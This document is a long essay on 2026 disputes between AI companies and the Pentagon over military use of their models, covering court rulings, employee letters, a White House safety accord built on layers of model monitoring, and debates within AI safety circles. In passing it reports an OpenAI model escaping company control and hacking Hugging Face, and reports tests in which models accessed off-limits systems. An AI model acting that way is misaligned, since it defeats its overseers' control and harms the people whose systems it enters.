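Belfield also listed the lack of unions as one of the researchers' weaknesses. In May 2026 DeepMind's British staff began campaigning for union recognition, which would create the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to Beatrice Nolan (2026). A union could protect people who speak out, and it would be harder to shut down than a mailing list. But under Britain's statutory procedure an employer does not have to bargain over anything except pay, hours and holidays, so Google could recognise the union and still refuse to discuss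 its work for the Pentagon.

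## AI companies founded on safety and the Pentagon, 2024–2026

Unlike Google, where employees had already fought over a military contract, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded with safety as a stated aim. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to make sure artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, would benefit everyone. Some of its employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more weight on safety. When both companies took defence work, the managers who signed the contracts came from the safety community, and other members had to decide whether to keep supporting them.

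### From a ban to classified networks

Until 2024, OpenAI's terms forbade "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company quietly deleted the ban that year, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), and by autumn was seeking closer ties with the Defense Department.

In November 2024 Anthropic announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use its Claude models through a Palantir system that ran on Amazon's cloud servers and could hold information classified up to secret. Anthropic's terms let agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, uncover covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warn of military activity in advance. The terms still prohibited the design or use of weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious hacking.

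Anthropic relaxed these terms as the work grew. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts this history. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance, and government customers had praised Claude's performance.

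Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company does defence work to protect democracies from autocratic rivals, a goal he considers existentially important. Its work with the Pentagon also gave Anthropic a commercial lead. In March 2026, Claude was in use on classified systems and its main rivals' models were not, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

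### Supporters disagree about the Palantir deal

The Palantir deal dismayed some people who had thought of Anthropic as the careful company. They pointed out that armed forces already used AI to produce targets faster than people could, apparently with little oversight. They also doubted that Anthropic could enforce its terms, since it could not inspect what an agency did with Claude on Amazon's hardware. Their broadest complaint was that by "safety" Anthropic meant preventing harm that nobody intended, and that it did not mind harm its customers intended.

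Lin's findings later confirmed the doubt about enforcement. The limits on military use were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

The complaint about the meaning of safety reflects a difference in aims. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI can accept an army using a reliable model, but someone who thinks safety means preventing deaths will object to a reliable model that helps choose targets, perhaps more than to an unreliable one.

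Anthropic's defenders thought a company at the front of the field could set an ethical example for the others. In *Department of War*, a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant recalled hearing this from a friend but doubted it, because if Anthropic's progress pushed rivals with looser standards to compete harder, its example would only speed everyone up. Other supporters complained that Anthropic's critics seldom faced the trade-offs the company had to make. Such online comments show what people were arguing about but are a poor guide to how many took each side.

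### What the 2025 contracts required

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to \$200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). The official announcements said little about the work. The Intercept sued for the records and in September 2026 published an account of more than 400 pages of them, many heavily redacted.

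The companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four contracts also mentioned refining the models for work on "autonomous systems".

The companies were to advise the Pentagon as well as sell to it. They would comment on its AI strategy, take part in crisis simulations, and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions, threats and plans. For people who believed officials underestimated AI, this was the kind of access insiders had long wanted.

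Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that companies should not be the ones to tell the government how dangerous their own products are. She thought they had so far given little evidence for their forecasts and had favoured risks that suited them, such as an arms race. David Parnas had made a similar complaint about the missile-defence computing panel in 1985.

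Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the companies' "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. She is right that the relationship was much closer than the public knew. The term "autonomous systems" is weaker evidence for her doubts, because it also covers unarmed drones and missile defences. Anthropic's objections had also never extended to all research on autonomous weapons. Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help make them more reliable.

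### Two restrictions

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under-secretary for research and engineering. The emails became public in the summer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concluded from them that the two men were really arguing about who decides how the military uses advanced AI.

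Amodei gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He objected to surveillance mainly on principle, arguing that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with the personal data that agencies may already buy. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that could disappear as the models improve. He has said that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence.

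In an email on 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposals were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing military operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use.

Missile defence was one source of distrust. Michael later said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A call would be useless if a missile were minutes away. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* includes Anthropic's reply that every version of its proposed contract would have let Claude support missile defence. Such a clause would have met the objection without requiring Anthropic to give up either restriction.

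The other source of distrust was the raid in Venezuela on 3 January, when American forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic submitted media reports in court that said it had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the operation had made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its technology in the raid. Lin noted that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop that use.

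### The February deadline

On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in all the Pentagon's AI contracts. Amodei then published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and newspapers quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were contradictory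 because they treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The company offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael publicly called Amodei a liar with a God complex.

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This went far beyond ending a contract, since a firm that sold boots to the Army, for example, would have had to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

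On 2 March, Michael called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI takes the contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the night of 27 February. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the deal came hours after Trump's order and a meeting of OpenAI's whole staff. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later admitted that it was "definitely rushed".

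Altman said the agreement respected principles that sounded much like Anthropic's. They prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required "human responsibility for the use of force", including with autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI also promised technical safeguards, and later said its contract ruled out using its technology for high-stakes automated decisions.

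In a memo to staff that leaked in early March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. The public cannot settle the argument from the contract, because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in the version dated 27 February that The Intercept obtained. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section.

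Another clause placed OpenAI engineers with the military, including in "warfighting support settings", to help run the system. These engineers might notice misuse that Anthropic could not have seen from outside, but they would also be working alongside the people whose orders they might need to question. Two other documents recorded the Pentagon asking OpenAI to make its model refuse fewer requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term.

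OpenAI's published descriptions do not show whether the Pentagon accepted binding limits from the company. If it did, it is hard to see why it could not accept similar limits from Anthropic. If the limits are not binding, OpenAI conceded the point that Anthropic refused to concede.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws against it. One law, Section 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems. The other is a broader supply-chain security act from 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review its use.

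In California, Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, the judges refused in April to suspend the other designation while they considered it. They said they did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

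| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain security act |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None once the Pentagon has the model | It shapes each new version through training |
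| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The two courts could reach different results without contradicting each other on the law, because the 2018 act is broader than the statute Lin interpreted. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, said the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of that statute. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter under the 2018 act.

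The courts also stressed different facts about how Claude works. A deployed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what the Pentagon types into it. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. Lin concluded from these facts that Anthropic could not disable Claude during an operation. Katsas replied that the Pentagon could not rely for ever on models "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic would influence how each replacement behaved.

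Katsas was right that training gives a developer lasting influence, but that is true of every developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic differed only in whether officials trusted it. The government had done something similar in 1954, when it treated Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb as a reason to doubt that it could trust him with secrets.

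The judges disagreed most directly about the reason for that distrust. Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a risk. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked its "rhetoric" in a post. Katsas answered that the Pentagon had acted when Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's long-standing support for AI regulation had not caused the exclusion.

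Michael's memo partly supports both, since he listed the refusal and the publicity. But a refusal to sign explains only why the Pentagon would choose another supplier, not why Hegseth told every defence contractor to stop all business with Anthropic, which Lin found he had no legal authority to do.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress had meant the 2018 act to cover deceptive tampering, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's terms or risk the same label.

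On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority had held that any error over notice was harmless because Anthropic had since been able to respond. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

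### How much work Anthropic lost

There is no published figure for how much classified work Anthropic has lost, but its clearest loss is its head start. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with companies including Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but not Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

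The military could not stop using Claude at once. In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. But in late March Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that American forces were using Claude extensively in the war with Iran. Some officials privately wanted to keep it, and some of Amodei's advisers thought the two sides had been very close to a deal. A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking said there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic agreed to allow any lawful use.

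Accounts differ on what happened to the contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled them after the designation. In the California case, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had not suffered much because its federal contracts were still in place. Lin attributed this to her injunction. Her account is the better evidence because she was responding to what the government had told her, but the appeals ruling has since given the Pentagon a stronger legal basis for excluding Anthropic.

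The designation also worried civilian customers. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic about it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the penalties would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if fully imposed, but they never took full effect. The government told Lin that the company's valuation had risen.

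Other parts of the government were meanwhile seeking Anthropic's help. In April the company began giving agencies access to Mythos, a new model it was using for cyber defence. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency had started to deploy it. This suggests that the agency, which handles some of the country's most closely guarded secrets, did not consider Anthropic a saboteur.

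### Should a supplier set limits?

Michael thought the government, not individual companies, should have the final say on how it uses AI, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, made the fullest case for this view. He argued that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and that if a supplier writes the rule into a contract, unelected executives gain a say in those decisions.

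Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, answered this charge and two others. Wiblin, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, had long argued for more government oversight of AI. He agreed that a government might reasonably drop a supplier whose conditions it found awkward. But he argued that while democracy lets voters choose the leaders who decide on national security, it does not require anyone to give those leaders whatever they demand or be ruined for refusing.

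This is a strong reply to the designation. It answers Luckey less completely, because he was worried about a supplier's influence during a contract. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic could not have cut the military off suddenly under its existing contract, which rules out the most alarming case. He also cited a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies' restrictions as to say that the military should use AI however it wanted. But elected governments may overrule popular opinion, so the poll does not settle who should decide.

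Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only outside party to file a brief for the government in the appeal, made a narrower argument. Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders could not be sure what it would allow. That uncertainty is a good reason to want a different supplier, which Lin had left the Pentagon free to find.

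The phrase "all lawful uses" also leaves a gap in the democratic argument, because officials in the executive branch would decide in secret what the law permits, and Congress has not written rules for AI surveillance. A statute would be a better answer to Luckey than a company's contract. One participant in the forum discussion noted that Amodei wants Congress to decide in the long run, but objected that if AI improves as fast as Amodei expects, any statute will soon be out of date. On that view, either the Pentagon or its suppliers will have to set limits in the meantime.

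### Hypocrisy and naivety

The investor Marc Andreessen alleged hypocrisy, writing that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin replied that people care how a government uses its control as well as whether it has any. Someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. This rebuts Andreessen's version of the charge, but it does not address Goodfriend's complaint that the companies signed military contracts the public could not read and then advertised strict limits.

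Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought Anthropic had been naive. Amodei had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson argued that no government would let a private company own something that powerful on its own terms. In his view, Anthropic had to accept a subordinate position or expect the government to try to destroy it.

Wiblin first objected that Thompson had gone from predicting what powerful governments do to excusing it. He also thought the prediction did not fit the facts. A government that feared private companies with weapons that powerful would regulate the whole industry, but this one had punished a single company and offered its competitors looser terms.

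The courts have given each of them some support. Wiblin, speaking on 25 March, expected an early injunction, and Lin granted one the next day. He also hoped that Anthropic would win a precedent protecting the whole industry from this kind of pressure, but the September ruling instead lets the Pentagon, at least for now, treat an open refusal as a security risk. If the ruling stands, the next company to consider refusing will have more to fear than Anthropic did in February.

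### Critics who wanted more

Some supporters of AI safety thought Anthropic had conceded too much before the argument began. Its surveillance restriction protected only Americans, and Amodei explicitly supported lawful foreign intelligence work. Participants from other countries noticed this, including one who admired the company's courage but pointed out that its two conditions did not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners.

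Another participant warned that Anthropic's position on weapons was not a moral stand, since the company was "just saying the tech isn't reliable yet". A third observed that Anthropic had chosen to work through Palantir and had denied any objection to the Venezuela raid. People who had opposed the Palantir deal in 2024 saw Anthropic as defending the last two limits on a kind of work it should never have taken on.

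These critics describe Anthropic's position accurately. Rejecting all military work, as they prefer, would have kept Claude out of the Iran war, though other companies were ready to supply their models. It would also have left Anthropic with nothing to withhold in February 2026. The company's refusal drew so much attention partly because the military was already using Claude and did not want to lose it. The critics can answer that the attention preserved neither restriction, since the Pentagon turned to suppliers whose terms it preferred.

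### What staff at rival companies did

In March, thirty-eight people who worked at major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its California case. They argued that the penalties would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood how AI might cause catastrophic harm. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another brief in the appeals court, speaking only for themselves.

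People who disagreed about weapons could still sign, because they only had to believe that the government should not punish a company for stating its limits. The same argument drew support from far outside the safety community. Fifteen groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the appeal, including retired military officers, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations and 149 former judges.

Wiblin noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had themselves backed the effort to overturn the designation. By May, each had an agreement for classified work. The companies could unite against the punishment because it threatened all of them, but they competed for the work that Anthropic had lost, and their employees did not stop them. The staff letter and resignations at Google came later in the year and concerned Google's own contract.

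### Hegseth's attack on effective altruism

In his post of 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Many of them work on AI safety or fund it, but they had no say over Anthropic's contract, and some had disliked the company's defence work from the start.

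In 1961 Senator Dodd had similarly treated Pugwash and Cyrus Eaton as one group despite their public break, whereas effective altruists had not publicly broken with Anthropic. Several effective altruists welcomed the attack. One wrote in the forum discussion, "I've never been more proud to be part of the Effective Altruism movement."

Another participant thought this reaction was foolish. The movement already had a bad name with about half of American politics, including the president and Elon Musk, who controlled a leading AI company. Celebrating a defeat would make that worse, even though the two sides did not have to be enemies over AI. The participant agreed that the designation was unjustified, but preferred the United States to have autonomous weapons if undemocratic countries were going to have them.

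Others replied that there was little left to gain by being agreeable, since Anthropic had worked with the administration in good faith, through a company close to it, and Hegseth had still attacked Anthropic. One asked what would remain of the effort to make AI safe if refusing to help build autonomous killing machines counted as posturing. One participant compared trying to win over Trump's supporters to the British Labour Party's attempts to appeal to the far right, which they thought had failed.

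Hegseth had made it harder for effective altruists to treat the contract as Anthropic's own business. Those who wanted to work with the administration on AI safety now had to overcome a public association with a company that officials had called a security threat. The attack also hurt the government's case, because Lin quoted the line about effective altruism as evidence that officials had punished Anthropic for its views.

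## How AI safety coalitions handled military questions in 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had accepted agreements for classified work. Many employees at these companies feared that AI would soon improve too fast for anyone to control, and wanted governments to act. To press for that, they had to work with people at companies whose military contracts they might dislike.

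### Two letters from company staff

During the standoff over Anthropic's contract, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They did not ask for an end to other defence work. The signers said officials were "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, and thought this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood. Nearly 1,000 people eventually signed, but OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February and Google followed in April.

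On 28 July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of a different danger, that companies could be close to automating AI research and that AI might then advance too quickly for people to understand or control. News had broken a week earlier that an OpenAI model had escaped the company's control and hacked another firm, Hugging Face. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the means to do so later. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

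A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the list soon passed 1,200 names, including senior executives. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives an early count by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), but the share of each company's staff who signed is a rough estimate because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

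| Company | Signers | Share of staff | Classified work for the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Refused the terms in February |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Accepted in February |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | Accepted in April |

The statement does not mention military use. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies also endorsed it. xAI was the one large American developer conspicuously missing. Military contracts don't explain its absence, since OpenAI and Google had them too.

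An employer's contract is a poor guide to what its employees think. Some of the people at OpenAI and Google who signed in July had probably also signed the February letter, though anonymous signatures make them hard to count. The executives on the July list had helped run companies that made opposite choices about the Pentagon, yet five months later they signed the same request. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the signers disagreed about AI itself. To sign, they only had to agree that the government should prepare.

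Both letters were attempts to solve the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described companies that increasingly expected to need a slowdown but could not risk slowing down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. The February signers had hoped for a similar effect, but they were asking managers to give up a contract immediately and defy their own government. The July signers asked that government for help, which required no immediate sacrifice from managers.

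### The extinction warning and the September calls

In early September, Jacob Coxon left the industry after working at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that several researchers at both companies publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

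Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, responded to an Anthropic researcher's warning about AI on 10 September, at a defence industry conference. He said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about unemployment and the destruction of humanity, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). He thought the free market, cooperation among companies and contact with the government could reduce the harm.

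Michael had reason to distrust a warning from Anthropic's staff, but Coxon had accused Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Michael's job was to speed up the military's use of AI, so he would probably have rejected the same warning from a company he liked.

Two days later, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed the idea within nine hours. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed, as did Elon Musk, whose company had been missing in July. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

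*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises three steps that Amodei had proposed. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with almost the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. None of the steps, as summarised there, was about how armies use AI.

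Amodei had already written about weapons in June, in a long essay called *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder, it considered fully autonomous drone armies and favoured an alliance of democracies. Saanya Ojha writes in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* that the essay also proposed limits on domestic autonomous weapons and restrictions on data brokers. Amodei needed nobody else's agreement for the essay, but he left weapons out of the three steps his rivals were being asked to support. The omission may have been tactical, or he may have thought of the slowdown as a separate problem.

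### The White House accord and the November proposals

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it too, and have independent board members oversee the process. The dangers listed include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.

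Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no provision on military use. The EU's AI Act explicitly excludes defence entirely, as *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) notes. Omitting military use may matter less than exempting it would, because the Pentagon uses versions of general models, so a company that follows the accord will already have checked much of what it later sells to the military. But none of the four layers would let an auditor find out whether an army had used a safe model to bomb the wrong building.

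Amodei signed the accord four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. He told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, and the vice-president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

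On 30 November Amodei called for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how quickly AI could improve itself, and government powers over the pace of the most advanced work. The limit on self-improvement might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Military use does not appear in any of the proposal's five headings.

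Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would serve its own interests. The charge has some merit, because a company that already employs many safety researchers can meet such rules more cheaply than a new competitor. But a limit on the most advanced models would restrict Anthropic more than almost anyone else. The charge also had nothing to do with weapons, and people had made it against AI companies that wanted regulation long before the Pentagon dispute.

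The proposals may do better in the new Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their leaders have called for a law on AI, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The White House may still oppose the proposals.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Michael told reporters on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI workload away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month. It had transferred the work on Maven, its targeting system, months earlier. Michael said the military had to be able to use any software it adopted "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way".

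The rest of the government was friendlier to Anthropic. The company was among those that met White House officials on 4 August to discuss how the government might review new models before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic was on the government's side again after a "kerfuffle". Even Michael said he was glad it had "fixed their issues with the rest of the government".

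OpenAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic refused them, but all three attended the same talks and signed the same voluntary accord. This suggests that accepting the terms did not give a company more say over safety policy. The administration did not want to regulate AI, whoever asked. Anthropic lost military work by refusing, but there is little sign that its refusal prevented a law that the wider campaign for AI safety would otherwise have won.

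The dispute may still have done damage that is harder to see. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and officials who had spent months calling Anthropic a security threat were unlikely to welcome its advice on anything else. But Amodei was also the industry's most prominent supporter of a slowdown, and that position would have annoyed the same people even if he had never argued with the Pentagon.

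Access does not prove that the campaigners were persuasive, either. Amodei pointed out that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for evaluators, so some of his agenda had reached the White House. But Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which their models accessed systems that were off limits. These incidents probably did more to bring the companies to the White House than any letter or essay.

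### Silence, limits, refusal or separate groups

Mowshowitz makes the best case for keeping joint statements narrow. The July signers could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether a slowdown was already necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, thought the signers were "softpedaling". He thought they should have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed this was better but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

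They were arguing about how plainly to describe the risk of extinction, but the same reasoning applies to weapons. Many people at OpenAI and Google would have read a sentence against autonomous weapons as criticism of contracts their employers had just signed. The Asilomar organisers kept weapons off the agenda for a similar reason, and they secured the safety rules they wanted.

Diplomats will find it harder to leave the military out of a treaty than the signers did in their seven-sentence appeal. The Pentagon runs the same general models that a slowdown would hold back, so any international limit must either cover military projects or let a government continue training under a military label. One commenter on Mowshowitz's article doubted that the letter would work, arguing that Washington would not give up control over "key military technology like AI".

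Amodei accepts defence work under limits. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which gives democracies a reason to use it for defence, and he wants rules to stop democracies from turning it on their own citizens. But the Pentagon will not accept a supplier's limits and has found other suppliers. His approach is also in tension with his call for a slowdown, because the more the American military relies on AI, the more reason China has to keep developing it. Rivals can still limit a technology they both depend on, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile defences in 1972, but each needs to believe that the other is not using the pause to get ahead.

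The Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April wanted the company to refuse all classified work, because it could not see or stop what the military did in secret. Refusal at least keeps a company from helping with something its staff consider wrong. It is less useful for changing what the military does, because a company that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors, as the July signers pointed out in another context. The Pentagon replaced most of Anthropic's classified work in only about six months. A joint refusal might have been much more effective, which is why the February signers asked for one, but OpenAI's managers accepted a contract within days.

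The fourth possibility is to divide the work, so that some groups advise governments, others protest and others keep to risks unrelated to weapons. Victor Weisskopf defended a version of this at MIT in 1969. AI groups already do some of this without a plan. Soares can ask for a halt because he doesn't need an AI company's permission, while employees sign milder statements, and separate organisations campaign against autonomous weapons.

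Separate groups let people support one cause without endorsing another, and blunt outsiders may make employees look reasonable by comparison. But opponents can ignore the boundaries between them, as Pete Hegseth did when he blamed effective altruism for Anthropic's contract terms.

### Researchers as arms controllers

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI researchers should take up military questions directly. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but wrote in a personal capacity. They argue that researchers have concentrated on superintelligence while armies and arms companies have been adopting existing models. They say diplomats cannot limit those uses without a way to check that the other side is complying, and that only people who understand AI can invent one.

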